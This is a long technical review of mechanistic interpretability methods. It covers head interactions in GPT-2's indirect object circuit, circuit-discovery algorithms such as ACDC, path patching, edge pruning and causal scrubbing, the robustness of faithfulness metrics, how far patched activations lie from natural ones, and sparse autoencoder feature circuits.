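The sign of a head's INT doesn't show which other heads it interacts with. Three backup heads (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) have a negative INT, which suggests that they share a function with the name movers. But ablating the name movers hardly changes these heads' effects, with cross-interactions of at most 0.02 in size. Another backup head, L10H2, has an INT of only −0.07, yet its NIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated.

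Harmful heads make the signs even harder to interpret. The negative name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads, much as the heads that detect the repeated name do. Ablating S-inhibition head L8H6 reduces the harm done by the negative name mover L10H7, moving its NIE from −1.25 to −0.62, so the cross-interaction is positive, as it would be for two redundant helpful heads. If the output is −(A × B), for example, removing either head raises it by 1, and so does removing both. The xINT is then +1, even though each head has an effect only when the other is present.

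### Interaction as information

Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't recommend trying to remove interaction from the measurements, because only an exhaustive search over combinations of components is guaranteed to control for it, and that is impossible in a large model. They instead treat interaction as meaningful in itself, as the epidemiologists Ikram and VanderWeele proposed in 2015. A researcher who has already noised a component can calculate its INT with just one more patched run, in which the component is denoised.

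In the indirect object circuit, PIE and INT together separate several kinds of head. The name movers and the backups most like them have a positive PIE and a negative INT. The heads that detect the repeated name have a PIE near zero and a positive INT, as in the AND pattern. The negative name movers have a negative PIE and a positive INT, because the rest of the network partly offsets the harm they do. These groups fairly closely match the roles that Wang and colleagues had found by other methods.

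That agreement depended on a well-understood circuit. Its groups have distinct functions, and Wang and colleagues had already tested combinations of them. In a model whose components have mixed functions, one INT value may combine several unrelated interactions. A low INT alone also does not guarantee that conclusions from a single component are safe, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues say INT can identify cases where they are. Head L11H2 has an INT of only 0.002, yet ablating the name movers changes its effect from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

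They see INT mainly as a way to choose which combinations to test. A large value is a sign that a component's rank depends on the prompts and on the state of the network. Grouping components with similar values could reduce the number of combinations to test.

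## How do circuit-finding methods deal with dependence between components?

Measuring every interaction in a network would require ablating its components in every combination. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Testing every triple on 1,000 prompts would take almost half a billion runs and would still miss any interaction that appears only when four heads are ablated together. The usual graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections between components, which form more than 500 million pairs. Circuit-finding methods therefore test a small selection of combinations, and each method misses some kinds of dependence.

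### Patching a single connection

The effect of ablating a head does not show which later components used its output. Path patching separates these routes. Wang and colleagues used it in 2022 to trace the indirect object circuit, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues generalised it a year later in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. Testing the connection from head A to a later head B takes three steps:

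1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and save the output of every head.
2. Run the clean prompt again with A at its corrupted value and all other heads held at their clean values. Save the input that reaches B.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, overwrite B's input with the saved one, let everything after B recompute, and measure the logit difference.

The other heads stay fixed in the second step, so A can affect B only directly or through the MLP blocks between them. But the test changes only one route at a time, so if A and another head can each supply B with the same information, as in the max(A, B) network, path patching shows no effect for either connection.

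### Pruning connections one at a time

Path patching required a researcher to choose each connection by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search. The user picks a task, a graph of the model and a threshold. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, replacing the activation on one connection at a time with its corrupted value. If the output changes by less than the threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently and tests the next one in the reduced network.

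ACDC partly accounts for redundancy because it leaves earlier removals in place when it tests later components. In the max(A, B) network, if it tests head A first, the output doesn't change, so it removes A. The output now depends on B alone, so ACDC keeps B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. Both circuits preserve the output, but neither shows that the network had two heads that could each produce it.

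*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports that the order of testing significantly affects how well ACDC performs. By default, ACDC tests the heads of a layer in order of their index numbers, which are arbitrary. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) shuffled this order on the indirect object task and kept the threshold the same. The resulting circuits had 353 connections on average. Of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

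Small losses can also accumulate, because the threshold applies to each removal separately. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) ran ACDC on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. They measured changes in the output by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The threshold for each removal was 0.00063, but the finished circuit differed from the full model by 0.28, about 440 times as much.

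Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaced the thousands of separate runs with the kind of gradient estimate that Li and Subramani used, so it can score every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass. It is faster but worse at detecting redundancy. Chen, Yang and colleagues, who introduced the AND, OR and ADDER labels, conclude that gradient estimates based on noising miss every connection in an OR gate, while ACDC usually finds one. In max(A, B), for example, EAP scores each head while the other is on, so neither seems to matter.

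### Resampling everything a hypothesis leaves out

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 to test an existing hypothesis about which parts of a network matter and what they compute. The experimenter replaces every activation that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with its value on a randomly chosen prompt, and each relevant activation with its value on another prompt for which the hypothesis predicts the same result. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

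Replacing many activations together can expose a redundant component. Suppose heads A and B are both 1 on half of the prompts and both 0 on the rest, and the network outputs max(A, B). A researcher claims that only A matters. Scrubbing replaces B's value with its value from a random prompt. When A is 1, this doesn't change the output, so noising B only in that case would miss its effect. When A is 0, B is 1 half of the time and makes the output wrong, so accuracy falls to 75 percent.

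A hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing even if it is false or explains nothing. If it claims that every activation matters and that no two prompts are interchangeable, it allows no replacements and so gets a perfect score. A false hypothesis can also pass because its errors cancel, as when it omits both a head that raises the right answer's score and one that lowers it. Geiger and colleagues later described path patching and causal scrubbing as special cases of causal abstraction, which gives researchers a common way to state what each test compares.

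### Choosing all the parts together

Mask methods evaluate each connection in combination with the others. Edge Pruning (2024) and DiscoGP (2025) give every connection a number between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). An optimiser adjusts all the numbers at once to keep the circuit's output close to the target, with a penalty for each connection kept. Each method then rounds the numbers to 0 or 1.

The penalty on kept connections favors removing redundant parts. If losing the output of max(A, B) adds 1 to the loss and each kept connection adds 0.1, the total is 0.2 with both heads, 0.1 with one and 1 with neither. The best circuit therefore contains one head, and which one depends on the starting values of the masks. The overlap between circuits also depends on what they are trained to match. When Chen, Jin and colleagues had Edge Pruning match the model's probabilities for every word, the least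 similar pair of indirect object circuits shared 34 percent of the connections found in either. When the circuits only had to predict the right name, the figure was 6.4 percent.

In *S3martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) learn masks for attention heads and neurons along with a rough role for each, either transforming information or passing it on. When they removed their circuits from GPT-2, its accuracy at giving the last letter of a three-letter acronym fell by 97.5 percent, compared with an average of 54.7 percent for circuits found by activation patching. They suggest that activation patching did worse because it evaluates components independently and may miss interactions.

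The comparison gives only limited support to that explanation. The activation patching result had a standard deviation of 38 points over three runs. Two other mask methods did substantially worse than S3martCirc, so optimising the parts together cannot explain all of its advantage. A large drop after removal could also occur because the circuit includes components that nearly every task needs.

Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced in 2024, replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage to the model's performance. For a circuit, it chooses the constants for all the excluded components together. Suppose a network outputs A × B, and B is 1 on every prompt. Zero ablation of B eliminates the output, while optimal ablation sets B to 1 and finds no loss, because B never varies. This avoids mistaking the effect of an arbitrary replacement value for the importance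 of the component, but it doesn't reveal that A's effect depends on B being nonzero.

### Averaging over subsets

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a network, the experimenter starts with every component off and switches them on in some order. A component's contribution is the change in output when it comes on, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders:

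φ(*j*) = average of [*V*(*S* with *j*) − *V*(*S*)]

Here *S* is the set of components already on, and *V* is the output. Unlike a single ablation, the average covers every state of the other components. There are too many orders of 144 heads to try them all, so researchers sample some of the orders.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) points out that a redundant part can still receive a positive Shapley value. In one example, *X*₁ influences *X*₂, which influences *X*₃, which influences the outcome. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, although the first two variables add nothing once *X*₃ is known. The paper's method, also called MinShap, takes the minimum of each variable's marginal contributions instead of their average, and scores the variables 0, 0 and 1. The table shows the results of both methods on the two-head networks.

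| Output | Shapley value of A | MinShap score of A | Loss from removing A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| max(A, B) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A × B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley value is the same whether two heads combine through a maximum or a product. Averaging gives each head half of the joint effect in both cases, so the value doesn't show how the heads depend on each other.

MinShap gives both heads of the product a score of 0, even though both are necessary. Its guarantee requires that a component which adds nothing in one context also adds nothing when more components are on. An AND gate violates this condition, because A adds nothing until B is on. Zheng and Raskutti mainly address variable selection in statistics, where they derive the condition from assumptions about the causal graph, but they have to assume it for attention heads and circuits.

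### Searching for gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues run both noising and denoising on every connection and combine the results to find all three kinds of gate. This takes only about twice as much computation as an ordinary search. They added the combined search to ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning and ran it on GPT-2 small.

The combination made circuits more complete, meaning that removing a circuit did more damage than removing an equally large one found by noising alone. The circuits also varied less between runs. The improvement was largest for EAP, which otherwise misses OR gates entirely. The circuits performed about as well by themselves as those found by noising alone, as expected, because a circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate to work.

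The gates ACDC found on the indirect object task also fit the heads' known roles. OR gates mostly joined components with the same role, while AND gates joined components with different roles. But a search that scores each connection using only the clean and corrupted states still misses the network that needs two of its three heads.

### Four tests of a finished circuit

Wang and colleagues called a circuit complete if it and the full model behave alike after any subset of the circuit is removed from both. A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test, so researchers can only sample them. Later studies often remove the whole circuit instead and measure how much the model's performance drops.

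*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post in the 2026 series "Which Circuit is it?", treats the circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment. Patching each of them in both directions gives four scores.

| Score | What the experimenter copies | A good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clean circuit into a corrupted run | restores the behaviour |
| Necessity | Corrupted circuit into a clean run | loses the behaviour |
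| Completeness | Clean environment into a corrupted run | does not let the behaviour return |
| Independence | Corrupted environment into a clean run | keeps the behaviour |

Sufficiency and independence tests both combine a clean circuit with a corrupted environment, but they can give different results because patching fixes the copied values while everything else is recomputed. A sufficiency test fixes the circuit's values, so the environment cannot change them. An independence test instead fixes the environment's corrupted values, which can then affect the circuit as it is recomputed.

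The series applied the scores to a toy network with two leading candidates, subcircuits 34 and 44. Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but subcircuit 34 alone had the highest scores for completeness and independence, so the candidates differed in how they depended on the rest of the network. Versions of subcircuit 34 with the same neurons but different connections tied on all four scores, so even in a network that small, the tests could identify the circuit's neurons but not its connections.

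### Rival circuits for one task

Theorems and toy experiments had already shown that several explanations can fit one network. Chen, Jin and colleagues looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small by modifying DiscoGP to penalize reusing connections from an earlier circuit. They set everything outside each circuit to zero. Two circuits for identifying indirect objects, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name on every prompt. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of all the connections that appear in at least one of the two circuits. This is still about twice the overlap expected from two random selections of the same sizes.

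They argue that such circuits coexist in the normal model and that each supports the task independently. But in their removal test, removing the first circuit from the full model lowers accuracy to 46.2 percent, about the level of guessing, even though all but 96 of the second circuit's connections remain. Either those 96 connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive. In the latter case, the second circuit would be sufficient in isolation but not causally separable from the rest of the network.

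An even smaller circuit raises the same doubt. Its three connections run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to head L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. By itself, the circuit produces the right name 86.7 percent of the time, even though L10H7 is a negative name mover, which normally works against the right answer. The middle connection affects only what L10H7 copies, and no connection reaches the inputs that control where it attends. The head therefore probably spreads its attention evenly and suppresses the repeated name more than the other because it appears twice. That would give the right answer without the steps that Wang and colleagues described.

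Removing any one of the three connections from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8 percent or more, but removing any two lowers it to between 31 and 32 percent. The network that needs two of its three heads shows the same pattern.

### Circuits that vary with the input

Bayat Makou and colleagues held the task fixed and changed how common the words in the prompts were. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers used four ranges of word frequency and a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times for each. This gave 75 circuits across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

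Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the circuits for words of different frequencies had different connections, and that those for rarer words were larger. But connections found at only one frequency also helped at the others. In the four larger models, the connections common to most frequencies retained at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches at a single frequency also gave different circuits that worked equally well. The researchers call this phantom specialization and conclude that structural differences alone are not enough evidence that circuits use different mechanisms.

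A negative result like this could mean the tests were too weak. To check, the paper trained small transformers to switch between copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer, and the same tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed very small advantages for a circuit's own frequency, and they did not cover whether models specialise by token position or by features inside a component.

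Scoring methods can also hide what a circuit is missing. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections the search rejected. In the copying experiments, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected connections. A high score for a list of heads may therefore depend heavily on connections outside the proposed circuit.

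### When the score favours the worse circuit

Even a perfect search would return the wrong circuit if the score it used favoured that circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely it matched the full model's probabilities. They then measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts or, for one of the four tasks, how often it gave the correct answer.

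On four tasks in pretrained language models, the circuit that did worse on new prompts had the better faithfulness score in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the search method. These figures are for resample ablation, where choosing circuits by this score lost only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since a circuit can match the full model's probabilities more closely and still give the wrong answer on a few prompts where the leading answers are almost equally likely. Zero ablation caused much larger errors. On one task with a known mechanism, the circuits that scored higher than the true one agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often than it did, on average.

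Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to the experimenter replacing signals that the circuit's own components depend on. To test this, they chose 100 pairs with a persistent wrong ranking and restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, both on the prompts used to choose the signals and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of incoming connections was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so the result shows only that some restoration usually corrects the ranking.

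The test on new prompts also replaces signals outside the circuit, so it measures behaviour under intervention and does not identify the true mechanism. Published circuits are also an imperfect standard. The published circuit for completing Python documentation matched the full model's answer only 34 percent of the time, and three of the four search methods found circuits that did better on average.

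### Stating the assumptions

A position paper from May 2026 asks researchers to say what their causal claims take for granted. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that a good score doesn't establish that a proposed mechanism causes the behaviour. For activation patching, they list three assumptions:

- The chosen components include all the causal routes.
- Patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit.
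- The output measure captures the behaviour in question.

Some researchers want papers to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim. They also want papers to name the strategy that supports the claim, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. The backup heads in the indirect object circuit may violate one such assumption, depending on whether those heads count as dormant in the intact model.

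None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as evidence for a causal claim without stating the assumptions behind it, and three more did so partially. One person coded the papers, and the sample was not random.

In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers and again found no dedicated sections. Between 19 and 26 of the papers treated a measure as causal support, depending on how the auditors resolved disagreements. But the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues, so they could not have found a section in the body of a paper. They agreed on only 57 percent of the papers when judging whether the authors had disclosed their assumptions.

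## Can the intervention itself distort the result?

A patch combines part of one run with the rest of another, which may put the network in a state that no prompt produces. The network still computes an output from that state, but the output may not show how the parts depend on one another in normal use.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate the problem with a layer that reads four activations and chooses between two answers by the sign of

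*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + ½*h*₃ + ½*h*₄

On every input, *h*₁ equals *h*₂, so the two cancel and the decision depends on *h*₃ and *h*₄. One input gives the activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and *y* = 1. Another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and *y* = −1. If an experimenter copies only *h*₂ from the second run into the first, the activations become (1, 3, 1, 1) and *y* flips to −1, as if the decision depended on *h*₂.

Causal separability doesn't prevent this. The four effects add up exactly, and raising *h*₂ by 2 lowers *y* by 2 whatever the other activations are. This correctly measures *h*₂'s effect in the equation, but no input changes *h*₂ without also changing *h*₁. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models. But neurons that erase part of an earlier component's output come close to it, because their activations normally follow that component's.

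### How far patched states lie from natural ones

Overwriting single activations can put a network into a state that never occurs naturally, unless every combination of the activations' natural values also occurs naturally. Suppose the natural states of two activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Copying the first activation from the state (1, 0) into the state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that, among shapes without dents or holes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem.

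Grant and colleagues also measured how far patched states are from natural ones in language models. They used the Earth Mover's Distance, which is roughly the average distance one would have to move the points of one cloud to turn it into another. They tested three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and distributed alignment search. With all three, the patched states were further from natural states than natural states were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this alone doesn't make the conclusions of such experiments wrong.

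Whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim being tested. If later layers don't use a direction, moving a state along it can't change the network's answer, but it could still mislead a researcher studying a layer in between.

A patch can distort the result by activating a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one example, a network adds up three units and outputs A if the total is positive. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and natural B inputs activate none of the three. Adding the average difference between A and B states to two B states changes both outputs to A. In one case, the positive total comes from the first unit, as it can on a natural input. In the other, it comes entirely from the third unit, which no natural input activates. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would count both patches as successes.

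The same patch can also cause a change in behavior that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and a signal from the context to the network. After the patch, with the third unit active, the network switches to C when the signal exceeds 0.75, rather than the 1.25 required in an unpatched state. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss this change, and nobody can test every context.

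One remedy is to add a penalty to the training of distributed alignment search. For each patch, the penalty is the patched state's distance from the average of natural states that already have the values the patch is supposed to produce. On artificial data with ten classes, training on this penalty instead of on behaviour lowered the Earth Mover's Distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange intervention accuracy stayed above 99 percent. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. Alignments trained on one group of the artificial classes also transferred better to another group.

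This result shows that researchers can keep patched states closer to natural ones, but it doesn't show that doing so eliminates the harmful cases. The penalty applies equally to harmless and harmful divergence, and even a small divergence may be enough to activate a hidden pathway. Researchers also have to rely on the algorithm they are trying to test when they choose which natural states to average.

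### A patch through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already argued that patching a subspace, meaning one or more directions in activation space, can credit the wrong one. Their example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three neurons:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*

output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The first neuron is disconnected, since it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, since it could change the output but is 0 on every input. The third does the copying.

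The trouble arises with *h*₁ and *h*₂, which have the values (1, 0) on the input 1 and (5, 0) on the input 5. Suppose an experimenter patches from the second run into the first along the diagonal, the direction in which both neurons rise equally. The nearest points on the diagonal are (0.5, 0.5) for the first run and (2.5, 2.5) for the second, so the patch adds 2 to both neurons, giving (3, 2). With *h*₃ still at 1, the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. Patching either neuron alone leaves the output at 1, because *h*₁ is disconnected from the output and *h*₂ is dormant on both inputs. The diagonal patch changes the output because it uses the variation in *h*₁ to activate *h*₂.

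Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the two names, then patched along it between sentences that differ only in that order. The table shows how much patching reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100 percent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

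| Where they patched | One direction | Same direction, ignored part removed | Everything there |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block of layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The MLP block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect. Most of the MLP patch's effect depended on these dimensions, while the residual stream patch's effect hardly depended on the dimensions that don't affect the name movers' queries. Patching the whole MLP block even helped the model slightly. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which makes it hard to believe that the block had learned to represent the order of the names.

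They found the same effect in GPT-2 XL when they patched facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Editing a model's weights can also work through a dormant pathway, which would explain why other researchers had managed to edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the removal test also rejects directions that everyone accepts. They apply it to *h*₃ in the copying network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from 5 into 1 using only the second part, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 percent of the effect remains.

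That figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, gives an output of 5 with no loss, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the loss. But the diagonal direction then passes the test too. The output responds only to the direction along (0, 2, 1), so removing everything that doesn't affect the output leaves that direction, whichever one the experimenter started from. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. It can be informative in GPT-2's MLP block, whose output matrix responds to 768 directions.

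The broader objection does not depend on this calculation. Wu and colleagues point out that natural activity usually varies along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can overlap with those directions. They regard Makelov and colleagues' findings as facts about the geometry of representations, not as an illusion. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the three neurons makes the diagonal look like the faithful direction. Their case for an illusion in GPT-2 depends partly on treating the MLP block and the residual stream as separate units.

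The two sides also disagree about how much the MLP patch achieved. It made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases, compared with 74.8 percent for the residual stream direction. Wu and colleagues read 4.2 percent as a failure to find anything. They note that the logit difference can halve while the answer stays the same, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components share the signal, and that three patches of this size would change the answer. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual recall experiment is harder to answer. Each direction there was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may only return the second fact's answer.

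The papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order experiment and also found a good match in the residual stream (70 percent) and almost none in the MLP block (4 percent). *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) treats as established that a patch can succeed through a dormant pathway, and describes the dispute as being about how common this is in practice. It also provides test cases in which the harmful interventions are known, so researchers can score methods for detecting them.

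Whether to call the result an "illusion" matters less than what a researcher claims from it. A successful patch along the diagonal shows that moving the state in that direction changes the answer, but it does not establish that the network uses that direction to copy its input.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

The replacement value matters even when a researcher patches whole components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the indirect object circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported 87 percent faithfulness.

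Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score. With the token positions Wang and colleagues specified, the median was well over 100 percent, meaning the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position lowered them further. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

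The order of the arithmetic can also change a circuit's score. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100 percent. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gives the lower score for their circuit. A few of the scores on single prompts reached tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide large errors in both directions.

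Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method helps to define the task. One of their examples is a compiled Tracr network that reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only token positions, which are the same on every input. This connection seems unnecessary under resample ablation, which replaces the information with an identical copy, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Three search methods had appeared to miss parts of the right circuit in such networks. All three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the right circuit by resample ablation, which the methods already used, and had every method search over connections.

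### A different sample, a different circuit

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard ask how much a circuit depends on the particular prompts in the dataset. They first measured the effect of every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, by patching each one. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was about half its average. With edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

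They then drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of these circuits shared on average 56 percent of the connections found in either circuit. The average was 79 percent for freshly generated datasets and 80 percent for paraphrased prompts, which they used on only two of the tasks. Part of the difference may arise because a sample drawn with repeats contains only about 63 percent of the original prompts.

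Changing the settings of the search had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, two versions of the same method found circuits of 28 and 10 connections for Greater-Than. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 8.6 percent, yet they differed from the full model's answers about equally often, on 19 and 20 percent of prompts. On the indirect object task, two settings gave circuits that shared a single connection. But every circuit for that task differed from the model's answers on at least 69 percent of prompts, so the low overlap is stronger evidence of failed searches than of rival mechanisms.

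The strength of the corruption also affects the result. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the prompt's token vectors in GPT-2 small, and the circuits they found changed with the amount of noise. This is unsurprising, since interaction effects grow with the size of a patch.

Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that circuits with different connections don't necessarily use different mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues count every connection equally, so a stable core could be hidden among many borderline connections that come and go.

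### What a careful study reports

Researchers should report the replacement value they used, the token positions they changed, and whether they ablated components or the connections between them. If the replacement value is an average, they should also report which prompts they averaged over. Without these details, readers can't tell what was tested when a circuit is described as "87 percent faithful".

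A patching study should also report how far the patched states lie from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state is from the average, given how much the activations naturally vary and how they vary together. Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The state (1, 1) is at a distance of about 1, but (1, −1) is at about 14, even though each activation is equally far from its own average in both states. Checking each activation separately would miss a patch that gives the two an unusual combination of values.

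By default, the library flags distances above 2. That limit looks far too low for activations with 768 dimensions, where a typical natural state lies at a distance of about 28 if the activations are normally distributed. Researchers need to set the limit by measuring natural states that they did not use to fit the distribution. The library then labels a distant state harmful if the patch has a large effect and harmless if the effect is small, but this is only a first guess, since an effect that is small on one set of prompts may be large in another context. It also helps to measure the effect at several patch strengths, as with the dose law, whose straight lines are reliable only within the natural range.

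Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the circuit search on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting the average overlap between the circuits found. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if that average is at least 80 percent. In their own experiments it was 56 percent.

Finally, a study should report results under more than one kind of ablation, because disagreement between them can be informative. If a connection matters under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, as in the Tracr network, it probably supplies something that stays the same across prompts. The researcher then has to decide whether supplying it is part of the task.

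## Do features or parameter directions separate better than heads and neurons?

Heads and neurons are convenient units because software can overwrite each one in a single operation. But training doesn't restrict each one to a single function, so the interaction between two heads may partly reflect a poor choice of units. Researchers have also tried using directions in activation space and parts of the weights as units.

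### Three features in two dimensions

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues studied this in 2022 with a small network that squeezes its inputs through a narrow hidden layer and then reconstructs them. Suppose the hidden layer has two neurons and has to store three features, each either present (1) or absent (0). For each feature that is present, the network adds one of these vectors to the hidden state:

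feature 1: (1, 0)

feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The vectors point 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network multiplies the hidden state by that feature's vector, entry by entry, adds the two products, and replaces a negative result with zero.

| Features present | Hidden state | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
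| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, with the second neuron ablated | (−0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The network reads each feature correctly when it occurs alone, but when features 1 and 2 occur together, both readings fall from 1 to 0.5. Removing feature 2 then returns the reading of feature 1 to 1, but removing it when feature 1 is absent leaves that reading at 0. The features are therefore not causally separable, although they rarely interfere if each one is rare. If each occurs independently in 5 percent of inputs, two or more occur together in only 0.7 percent.

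Neurons are worse units than features here. Ablating the second neuron doesn't affect feature 1 when that feature is active alone, but it makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable. Rotating the two neurons, as distributed alignment search does, can't help, because a two-dimensional space can't have three independent coordinates.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to recover the list of features from an activation vector *x*. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

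*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + ε

Each *v* is a fixed direction, each *f* is the strength of one feature, *b* is a constant, and ε is the error, the part the autoencoder fails to capture. Training keeps the error small and most of the strengths at zero. There can be many more features than the vector has dimensions. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many.

For the hidden state (0.5, 0.87), a good autoencoder would give strengths of 1, 1 and 0, which removes the interference in the simple readings. A researcher can then set *f*₂ to 0 and keep *f*₁ at 1, but the effects of the two features are still not separate. Setting *f*₂ to 0 subtracts *v*₂ from the hidden state, so a later layer that reads along *v*₁ gets 1 instead of 0.5.

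Marks and colleagues treated the features and error terms as nodes, estimated each node's effect on the output with gradients, and kept the nodes with the largest effects. They tested these feature circuits on four kinds of subject-verb agreement, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". In Pythia-70M, 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The corresponding numbers in Gemma 2 2B were 500 nodes and about 50,000 neurons. Ablating a few feature nodes also eliminated performance on the task, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

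The comparison is somewhat biased toward the features because an error node is a vector, not a single number. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted both models, so these circuits depend on parts nobody has interpreted. Marks and colleagues also scored only the later two thirds of each circuit, since early nodes respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words. The circuits they examined by hand, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, each had a faithfulness of just 0.21.

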